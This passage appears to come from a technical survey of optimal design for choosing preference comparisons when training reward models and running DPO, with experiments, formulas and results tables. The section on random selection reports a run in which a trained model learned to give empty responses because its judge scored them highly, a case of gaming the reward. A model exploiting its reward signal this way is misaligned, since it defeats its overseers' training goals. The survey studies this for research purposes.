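The small weight therefore needs on the order of 1/ε² answers, while each of the others needs a fixed number. A G-optimal rule always queries the weight with the largest variance, which keeps the number of answers per weight within a factor of two. Every weight then gets about as many answers as the small one needs, so the total is on the order of d/ε². The greedy rule stops querying each large weight once its sign is settled, so its total is on the order of d + 1/ε². Both totals omit logarithmic factors. With ten weights and ε = 0.1, the G-optimal rule needs about 11 times as many answers as the greedy rule.

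The example also shows a weakness in the goal. With ten weights, the greedy rule uses about 90% of its labels on the smallest one. Getting that sign wrong would lower the reward by only 0.1, and people choose the better alternative only 52% of the time. Someone who could tolerate mistakes on near-ties would need far fewer labels under either rule, and the large gap between the rules would mostly disappear. Regret-based selection instead ignores mistakes that barely lower the reward.

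### Tests of the sign criterion

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses. They used a small language model, Gemma 2, to turn each response into features, kept that model fixed, and learned only the weights on those features. Averaged over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design and two other methods. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but almost caught up. The D-optimal version did not use the labels to choose queries, so the test does not show whether the greedy rule would beat an adaptive D-optimal design.

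They then used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and had two larger reward models score the chosen responses. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A simulation tested the main algorithm on 60 easy comparisons, with reward differences of 0.61 to 1, and 40 hard ones, with differences of about 0.045 to 0.09. The algorithm settled the sign of more reward differences than the five alternatives after both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the rest because it kept selecting the hard comparisons, which all tested nearly the same combination of weights. But 20,000 labels for 100 comparisons is an average of 200 each, more than most projects could collect from people.

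### Learning from biased machine judges

Language models can label comparisons much more cheaply than people, but their labels differ systematically from people's. A model may favour longer responses, for example. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose comparisons for a language model to label when the goal is to learn what people want.

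A judge's errors can cancel out across the whole pool of comparisons but not across the queries a design selects, so checking the judge against people beforehand isn't enough. Suppose there are three kinds of comparison, in which the first response scores 3 higher, 2 higher and 1 lower than the second on some feature. People split evenly on all three, but the judge picks the first response 60% of the time. If the three kinds make up 10%, 20% and 70% of the pool, the judge's errors cancel out, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = 0. If a design uses each kind equally often, the errors no longer cancel, and the judge's answers wrongly suggest that people like the feature.

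Du and colleagues therefore estimate the reward and the judge's bias together. A person picks the first response with probability σ(w·z), and the judge does so with probability

q = σ(w·z + a·b),

where b lists the features of the comparison that may sway the judge, such as a difference in length, and a measures how strongly they do.

Each answer from the judge adds q(1 − q)zz′ to R, the information about the reward weights, and q(1 − q)bb′ to J, the information about the bias. It also adds q(1 − q)zb′ to X, which measures how much the two overlap. Human answers add only to R. The information about the reward that remains after allowing for unknown bias is

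R − XJ⁻¹X′.

The subtracted part is the information that the judge's bias could mimic. Suppose the reward depends on accuracy, but the judge may also favor longer responses. In comparison 1, the first response is 4 units more accurate and 2 units longer. In comparison 2, it is 2 units more accurate and 4 units shorter. The table shows the information per judge label when the weights on accuracy and length are both close to zero.

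| Judge labels | R | X | J | R − X²/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on comparison 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Two thirds on comparison 1, one third on comparison 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 2 | 2.78 |

Having the judge label only comparison 1 cannot separate its accuracy weight from its length bias, even though that comparison seems the most informative because its responses differ most in accuracy. However many labels are collected, they reveal only 4 times the accuracy weight plus 2 times the length bias. Adding comparison 2 separates them because its more accurate response is the shorter one. The numbers come from an example by Du and colleagues. With equal numbers of human and judge labels, the mixed design roughly halves the expected loss.

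The method also weights information by its effect on the policy, meaning how the language model will choose its responses. It minimises

½ trace[G(R − XJ⁻¹X′)⁻¹],

where G measures how much the policy changes when each reward weight changes. If all the responses that the model might give to a prompt are equally polite, then an error in the weight on politeness doesn't affect its choice, and G ignores it. Du and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no estimator can have a lower worst-case loss for a given design than this formula predicts. They use Frank–Wolfe optimisation to find a good set of comparisons.

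### The Chatbot Arena test

Du and colleagues tested their design on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between replies from two chatbots. They used 17 language models as judges. They tried 15 combinations of label counts, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated each test on 15 random splits of the data.

Their main measure was proxy policy regret, the loss from using a policy based on the learned reward. It is a proxy because they had to estimate people's true reward function from a separate set of human labels. The matched design in the table is the same as theirs except that it uses R alone, without subtracting what bias could mimic.

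| How the judge's comparisons were chosen | Mean regret, in thousandths | Human choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for judge bias | 1.99 | 58.27% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Matched design, not adjusted | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Highest entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |

The adjustment reduced mean regret by 29.1% compared with the matched design, and it helped in 14 of the 15 splits. Compared with plain D-optimal design, the reduction was 18.9%. The adjustment barely affected predictions of people's choices. Even random selection came within 0.05 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

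The benefit varied widely between judges. Three of the 17 account for almost two thirds of the total improvement over the matched design, and all three had biases that were very hard to distinguish from human preferences. The adjustment made no measurable difference for Llama 3 70B Instruct, whose bias overlapped least with human preferences. All the judges are older models, so the average benefit of 29.1% may not apply to current ones.

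### When the advantage reverses

The adjusted design depends on knowing which features sway the judge, and Du and colleagues have to learn these from earlier comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. With n new judge labels and m earlier comparisons, the expected loss is approximately

Φ/n + K/m.

Φ is the loss that would remain if the bias features were known exactly, and K measures how sensitive the design is to errors in them. Adjusting for bias lowers Φ but can raise K. The matched design is better when

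(n/m)(K_adjusted − K_matched) > Φ_matched − Φ_adjusted.

In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, the matched design had lower loss when there were a quarter or half as many earlier comparisons as new labels. The two designs were about equal when there were as many earlier comparisons as new labels, and the adjusted design was clearly better when there were twice as many.

The Chatbot Arena test was well on the favourable side of this threshold. It used 8,575 earlier human comparisons to learn the features, at least eight times the number of new judge labels, and did not count them in the budgets. Anyone with that many human labels could also estimate the reward directly, as Du and colleagues did to obtain their reference reward. The method seems more useful when a judge's known bias carries over to a new topic or group of people for which human labels are scarce.

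### When D-optimality is good enough

D-optimality is a sound default when a reward function will have several uses, or when researchers don't yet know how they will use it. Toubia and Hauser point out that if the decisions depend on as many independent combinations as there are weights, then

det(LM⁻¹L′) = det(L)² det(M⁻¹).

Since L is fixed, the design with the lowest D-error for the weights also has the lowest D-error for the combinations. A D-optimal design for the weights on speed and distance is therefore also D-optimal for the sum and difference of those weights.

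The Chatbot Arena results also support D-optimality when labels are fairly plentiful. In eight of the 15 budgets, including all five with 1,024 judge labels, the difference in regret between the D-optimal and adjusted designs could have been due to chance. D-optimality is also safer when there is little earlier data for learning the judge's bias, because it does not require a description of that bias.

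Researchers who do know the decision can calculate LM⁻¹L′ for a D-optimal design and for the best design for that decision, then compare the two to see how many extra answers the D-optimal design needs. For the robot, it needs twice as many answers as the best design if the only goal is to choose between speed and distance from pedestrians, but only 0.1% more if the goal is to get the signs of all three candidate queries right.

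## Query design for language-model reward models

Generating another response from a language model usually costs far less than having a person compare two of them, but developers have tended to generate only a few responses per prompt and have people compare either one pair or every pair. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, suggest generating many more responses and labelling only the most useful comparisons. Choosing those comparisons is like choosing survey questions from a list of candidate profiles, except that the features come from a neural network and can number in the thousands.

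### From responses to a design

The basic method has four steps:

1. Generate several responses to each prompt, and use a language model to turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Treat the reward as a weighted sum of these numbers, and calculate the difference vector z for each candidate comparison.
3. Find the share of the labelling budget that each candidate should get to maximise the determinant of the information matrix.
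4. Collect labels in those proportions, and estimate the weights.

Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, extended this to questions in which a person ranks a whole list of responses. Their method, Dope, represents a list by the difference vectors of all its pairs. If π(S) is the share of the budget for list S, the method maximises the determinant of

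V = Σ π(S) Σ zz′,

where the inner sum covers the pairs in S. They prove a version of the equivalence theorem for lists. The design with the largest determinant also minimises the largest value, over all lists, of z′V⁻¹z summed over the list's pairs, and this value equals the number of weights, d. There is always an optimal design with at most d(d + 1)/2 different lists. With 100 features that is 5,050, however large the pool.

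V treats the pairs in a ranking as independent, which overstates the information. If all the lists have the same length and the weights are close to zero, every list's information is overstated by the same factor, so the design doesn't change. V also leaves out the choice probabilities, so developers can calculate the whole design before collecting any answers. Mukherjee and colleagues tried a more adaptive version and saw no benefit for pairs.

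They also give an example in which random selection does badly. Suppose that 999 of 1,000 candidate comparisons have the same difference vector and the last has a different one. Random selection picks the unusual comparison, on average, once in every 1,000 labels. The optimal design uses half the labels on it, which makes learning the answer to that comparison 500 times as fast.

### The Frank–Wolfe algorithm

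Standard optimisation software can find the best shares for a few thousand candidates. For larger pools, researchers use a method that Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. For comparisons, it works as follows:

1. Start with any shares that make the information matrix M invertible.
2. Calculate the equivalence theorem's score, v = p(1 − p)z′M⁻¹z, for every candidate.
3. Pick the candidate with the highest score.
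4. Choose a step size α between 0 and 1. Multiply all the current shares by 1 − α, and add α to the share of the chosen candidate.
5. Repeat until the highest score is barely above d, when the equivalence theorem guarantees that the design is close to optimal.

The best step size is the one that maximises the new determinant, which is (1 − α)^(d−1) × (1 − α + αv) times the old one. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

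α = (v − d) / (d(v − 1)).

The table applies this to the delivery robot's three candidate queries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), starting with half the budget on each of the first two.

| Step | Chosen query | Score | Step size | Shares of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) | Determinant, relative to the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 50%, 50%, 0% | 53% |
| 1 | (1, −1) | 5.7 | 0.39 | 30%, 30%, 39% | 92% |
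| 2 | (1, 0) | 2.4 | 0.14 | 40%, 26%, 34% | 95% |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 2.3 | 0.10 | 36%, 23%, 41% | 96% |

The first step brings most of the improvement. Progress then slows because the algorithm can reduce the share of (0, 1) towards its best value of 6% only by increasing the shares of the other two. The slowdown hardly matters in practice, since the D-error is only 2% above its minimum after three steps. Each step adds at most one new query, so the algorithm can search a pool of millions and still return a short list.

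### When there are too many lists to score

Even one round of scoring is impossible for long rankings, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten responses from 100. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, score only a random sample of the possible lists at each step. Their algorithm, DopeWolfe, first calculates z′V⁻¹z for each of the 4,950 pairs of responses. It can then score any list by adding the stored values for its pairs. It also updates the inverse matrix after each step instead of recalculating it.

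The algorithm provably converges, but the bound on the number of steps is proportional to the number of possible lists divided by the number sampled. With 17 trillion lists and a sample of 100,000, that ratio is about 170 million. The proof makes the very pessimistic assumption that a step achieves nothing unless the sample includes the best list. In one test with 161,700 possible lists of three, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes, and about 100 steps were usually enough.

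### Savings in simulations

Mukherjee and colleagues compared Dope with uniform random selection, clustering, a design based on each list's average features, and an adaptive method by Nirjhar Das and colleagues. They measured how many pairs of responses each method ranked in the wrong order. The table shows how many answers Dope needed to match the best result of the closest alternative.

| Data | Query | Number of weights | Answers with Dope | Answers with the closest alternative |
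|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, 400 questions | Rank four | 36 | 60 | 100 |
| Nectar, 2,000 questions | Rank five | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| Anthropic preference data, 2,000 questions | Compare two | 36 | 300 | 1,000 |

These savings are large, but they were measured with simulated choices. For Nectar and the Anthropic data, the researchers compressed the embedding of each question and each answer from 768 numbers to ten or six, then multiplied every number for the question by every number for the answer. They fitted weights on these products to the real preferences and used the fitted model to simulate people's choices between answers. The simulated reward was therefore exactly a weighted sum of the features the method used, and real preferences are unlikely to fit that form exactly. The researchers left testing on language-model reward models to later work.

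Thekumparampil and colleagues ran similar simulations with 30,000 Nectar questions and two search datasets in which each question has 100 possible answers. With 100 to 1,000 queries, DopeWolfe ranked the answers more accurately than random selection and one clustering method on all three datasets. On the search datasets, it also beat a second clustering method, which needed too much memory to run on Nectar. When they used the search datasets' real rankings, DopeWolfe again beat random selection. But the simulations on search data used only one question from each dataset. With the question fixed, the 100 features of two answers can differ in only ten independent ways, so the method had to learn ten numbers.

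Some related methods have theoretical guarantees. Das and colleagues choose comparisons one at a time to reduce the largest error in any predicted reward difference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as seeking out the pairs the reward model is most uncertain about. Scheid and colleagues calculate a design in advance and, according to Han and colleagues, measure success by regret. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that most work of this kind proves that errors in the learned reward shrink as labels accumulate. Random selection also has this property if the pool is varied enough, so such guarantees don't show how many labels a design saves.

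### Choosing labels for a neural reward model

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) tested optimal design on neural reward models in *Reviving The Classics*. Each model passed a language model's embedding of a prompt and response through a small network with three hidden layers. The last step was a weighted sum of 64 numbers, so the researchers could calculate the Fisher information about those 64 weights, using the current model's p.

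Finding the best batch exactly is impractical. One approximation is to calculate p(1 − p)z′M⁻¹z for every candidate, where M is the information matrix for the whole pool, and favour the candidates with the highest values. This is the Frank–Wolfe score, calculated once instead of repeatedly. It favours feature differences that are rare in the pool, but it doesn't penalise near-duplicates within a batch. A second version adds the information from earlier answers.

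The experiments used embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B and prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data. In each round, the software drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, considered 20,000 of the possible comparisons, selected 125 to 1,000 for labelling, and retrained the network. A larger reward model supplied the labels. The researchers compared eight ways of choosing comparisons, including random selection, entropy, the largest predicted reward difference, information gain, and a design that leaves out p(1 − p).

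Shen and colleagues tested each learned reward on 500 new responses to each test prompt, measuring how well it ranked them and how good its top choice was. Both versions of the D-optimal method did best across the models and datasets, and their results varied less between runs. Both versions also improved with smaller batches, while the other methods showed no clear trend. Shen and colleagues plot learning curves but don't calculate the number of labels saved.

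This is better evidence than the earlier simulations because the true reward was not a weighted sum of the features, but it still doesn't account for human response error. In some tests, the software annotator also compared responses to different prompts, which made every method more efficient. A reward model can score any two responses on the same scale, but a person may not be able to say whether a recipe is better than an answer about tax law.

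### Active direct preference optimisation

Many developers now skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It uses the fact that a trained model implies a reward for every response y to a prompt x,

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π is the model being trained, π₀ is the reference model it started from, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference. A response has a high implied reward if training has made it much more likely. DPO fits the logit model to differences in this reward.

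Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, proposed one of the first selection rules for DPO:

1. Draw a large batch of prompts, and keep those for which the model's responses have the highest entropy, meaning that it is most uncertain what to write.
2. Generate two responses to each remaining prompt.
3. Select the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, and have them labelled.
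4. Retrain the model from its starting point on all the labels so far, and repeat.

They tested the rule on film reviews with a GPT-2 model and on summaries of Reddit posts with a Pythia model, each with about 800 million parameters. GPT-4 provided the labels and judged the results. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's reviews or to human-written summaries, averaged over nine runs.

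| Task | Labels | Random | Largest reward difference | Entropy, then reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 128 | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% | 59% |

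For reviews, the full rule did slightly better with 512 labels than random selection did with 768, so it needed about a third fewer labels. The first 128 labels brought no gain, because the model had not yet been trained on the judge's preferences. Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the reward difference alone, because the entropy step adds work and did not help consistently.

Selecting the largest reward differences is the opposite of utility balance. Muldrew and colleagues argue that it finds pairs on which the model is confidently wrong, and that these change the model most. The size of a DPO update is proportional to the probability the model gave to the response the judge rejected. If the model gives one response a 95% chance of winning and is right 70% of the time, this probability averages 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.32. For an evenly balanced pair, it is always 0.5. By this measure,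 confident pairs are better only if the model is wrong about them more than half the time. A more likely explanation for any advantage is that responses with very different implied rewards also differ in more ways, which makes z longer. As we saw for a single weight, this can outweigh the loss from a more predictable choice by the judge.

Kveton and colleagues applied D-optimal design to DPO. They treat everything before the language model's last layer as fixed, so the probability of preferring the first response is p = σ(β(w·z − b)), where b is the log of the ratio of the reference model's probability for the first response to its probability for the second. The information in one answer is then β²p(1 − p)zz′. Their algorithm repeatedly selects the comparison that most increases the determinant of the information matrix for labelling, and uses each prompt at most once. To save time, it scores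 only 256 random candidates at each step and re-estimates the weights only when the number of labels has doubled. A second version selects a smaller training set from existing labels, which saves computation rather than labelling.

They prove that the largest error in the predicted log-odds shrinks in proportion to d/√n, ignoring logarithms, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels. With 768 features and 10,000 labels, d/√n is 7.7. The theory assumes that the log-odds, w·z, are never larger than 1, so the guarantee is uninformative at that size. They report that the method worked well both in simulations and on language models.

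Han and colleagues focus on the final model's behaviour instead of the accuracy of every weight. Their design minimises the trace of IΣ⁻¹, where Σ is the average of zz′ over the design and I measures how much the model's responses change when each weight changes. In simulations, the loss was 4–44% lower than with Dope. They also trained Pythia 2.8B on half or 60% of Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons, and GPT-4.1 preferred its responses more often when they used their design to choose the comparisons. They compared their design with an arbitrary selection instead of several random ones, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from chance.

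### When training changes the embedding

When training changes a network's features, software has to recalculate the information from past answers. But it can't recover the labeling effort already used on comparisons that looked informative under the old features.

Han and colleagues replace the embedding difference with the gradient of the implied reward difference, which measures how the prediction would respond to a small change in each parameter. They prove that a design calculated from the starting model is nearly as good as one calculated from the best final model, provided that the two models' parameters are close enough. The guarantee weakens as the distance between them grows and eventually no longer applies, so a design made in advance is safest for light fine-tuning.

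An optimal design can also contain too little variety. Repeating a few hundred well-chosen comparisons is efficient if the features are fixed, but a network that is still learning its features has to be trained on many different responses. Repeated labels on the same pairs don't help it with other responses. Labelling each prompt only once, as Kveton and colleagues do, reduces this problem but is somewhat less efficient under the linear model.

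*ActiveDPO* (Lin et al., 2026) selects data using the language model being trained, so the selection changes as the model does. Lin et al. report better results than existing methods across several models and datasets. An earlier version, *ActiveDPO* (2025), bases its theory on the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network by a linear model around its current parameters. In Han and colleagues' simulation, ActiveDPO's loss was more than twice that of their own design, but they ran ActiveDPO with all queries chosen in one batch, which removes its main advantage.

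### A test in which random selection held up

Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive comparison with random selection in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 1.7B, Gemma 2B and Qwen2.5 7B with online DPO, in which the current version of the model writes the responses for each new round of labels. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness data and from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. As in Muldrew and colleagues' method, they first chose prompts by entropy and then chose pairs by difference in implied reward.

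The labels came from three reward models and three sizes of GPT-5. DeBERTa was a deliberately weak judge, Skywork a strong one, and Beaver specialised in safety. The researchers ran each setting three times. They measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, and the change in accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability. The table counts the settings in which random selection had the higher average win rate, and those in which average accuracy fell by more than nine percentage points.

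| Judge | Settings | Random had the higher win rate | Large fall in accuracy, random | Large fall in accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 27 | 17 | 6 | 3 |

With GPT-5 judges, random selection gave higher win rates than active selection in all six settings, by 3 to 19 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 7B, the largest model, active selection gave win rates of only 49% to 52% against the starting model, so training had barely improved it. Random selection reached 53% to 58%.

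Active selection also took 181 seconds per cycle to choose pairs and update the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection, because the software had to generate and score extra responses. This difference matters when another model provides the labels in seconds. It would matter much less if people spent an hour labelling each batch, but the extra computing is justified only if it reduces the number of labels needed, and here it did not.

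Active selection helped most clearly for Gemma 2B on harmlessness. The model's accuracy hardly changed with active selection, but with random selection it fell by an average of 9.6 points under the Beaver judge and 12.4 under the DeBERTa judge. In one Beaver run, the model learned to give empty responses because the judge rated them above its earlier answers. Its average response length fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate under that judge rose above 70%.

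Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile training more stable. The evidence is thin, because the standard deviation under Beaver was 15.9 points across three runs. One run losing about 28 points and the other two almost nothing would produce that spread. The pattern also didn't hold everywhere. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa, Llama lost 9.4 points on average with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection. Qwen3 and Gemma each lost more than nine points with Skywork under both methods.

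The study is strong evidence against using this rule by default, but weaker evidence against optimal design, which it did not test. The rule ignores which features a comparison would test and whether similar pairs are already in the batch. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, choosing pairs with the largest predicted reward differences also did worse than D-optimal design.

### Why random selection is hard to beat

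Oh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that modern language models acquire most of what they need during pretraining, so preference training mainly adjusts their style, and almost any varied set of comparisons is enough. The second is that the current model generates the responses, so even randomly chosen pairs are relevant to what it needs to learn next.

Both explanations are consistent with the gains Muldrew and colleagues found on older and smaller models. But the number of labels could also explain the difference. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, and their full rule's lead on reviews shrank from 5 points at 256 labels to 4 at 768. The settings in the later study imply about 10,000 labels per run. Neither study varied the model's prior knowledge separately from the number of labels, so we can't tell which matters more.

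The choice of measure matters too. For the earlier example of 999 identical comparisons and one unusual one, the table shows the variance of each predicted reward difference multiplied by the number of labels, assuming each answer is equally noisy.

| Share of labels for the unusual comparison | Variance, common comparison | Variance, unusual comparison | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
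| 0.1% (random) | 1.0 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| 50% (D-optimal) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3% (lowest average) | 1.0 | 33 | 1.06 |

Random selection has a very high prediction variance for the unusual comparison, but its average variance is no worse than that of the D-optimal design. In any linear model, random selection has an average prediction variance of d/n over the pool, while D-optimal design reduces the largest variance to d/n. Win rates and prediction accuracy on typical prompts are averages, so they may not show the main benefit of an optimal design. This pattern appeared in the Chatbot Arena test described earlier, where D-optimal design clearly beat random selection on regret but not on predicting people's choices.

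Choosing queries also helps less when the embedding has many dimensions and the pool covers them evenly. Suppose the candidates' difference vectors follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and people split about evenly on every comparison. The software then does best by picking the longest vectors. The table shows how much more information each label gives, on the scale of D-error, if people label only the longest 1%.

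| Number of features | Information per label, relative to random |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 36 | 1.7 |
| 768 | 1.14 |
| 12,288 | 1.03 |

In high dimensions, almost all the vectors have nearly the same length, so choosing among them makes little difference. Real embeddings are much less even, so a good design can help more. But the D-criterion gives every direction equal weight, including those unrelated to what people prefer. Mukherjee and colleagues note that random selection is known to perform competitively when features cover the space fairly evenly.

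Query selection has therefore worked best when the features were informative and fixed, the pool was large and uneven, and labels were few relative to the number of candidates. It also makes more sense when errors on rare comparisons have serious consequences, as they would for a model that seldom receives dangerous requests but must handle them well.

Developers can check part of this before paying for any labels. They can calculate M for a random selection from the pool, using their best guess at the weights, and find the largest score v among the candidates. The D-error of random selection is at most v/d times the lowest possible. If v/d is 1.2, a D-optimal design would save no more than 17% of the labels. A large v/d allows for greater savings but doesn't guarantee them.
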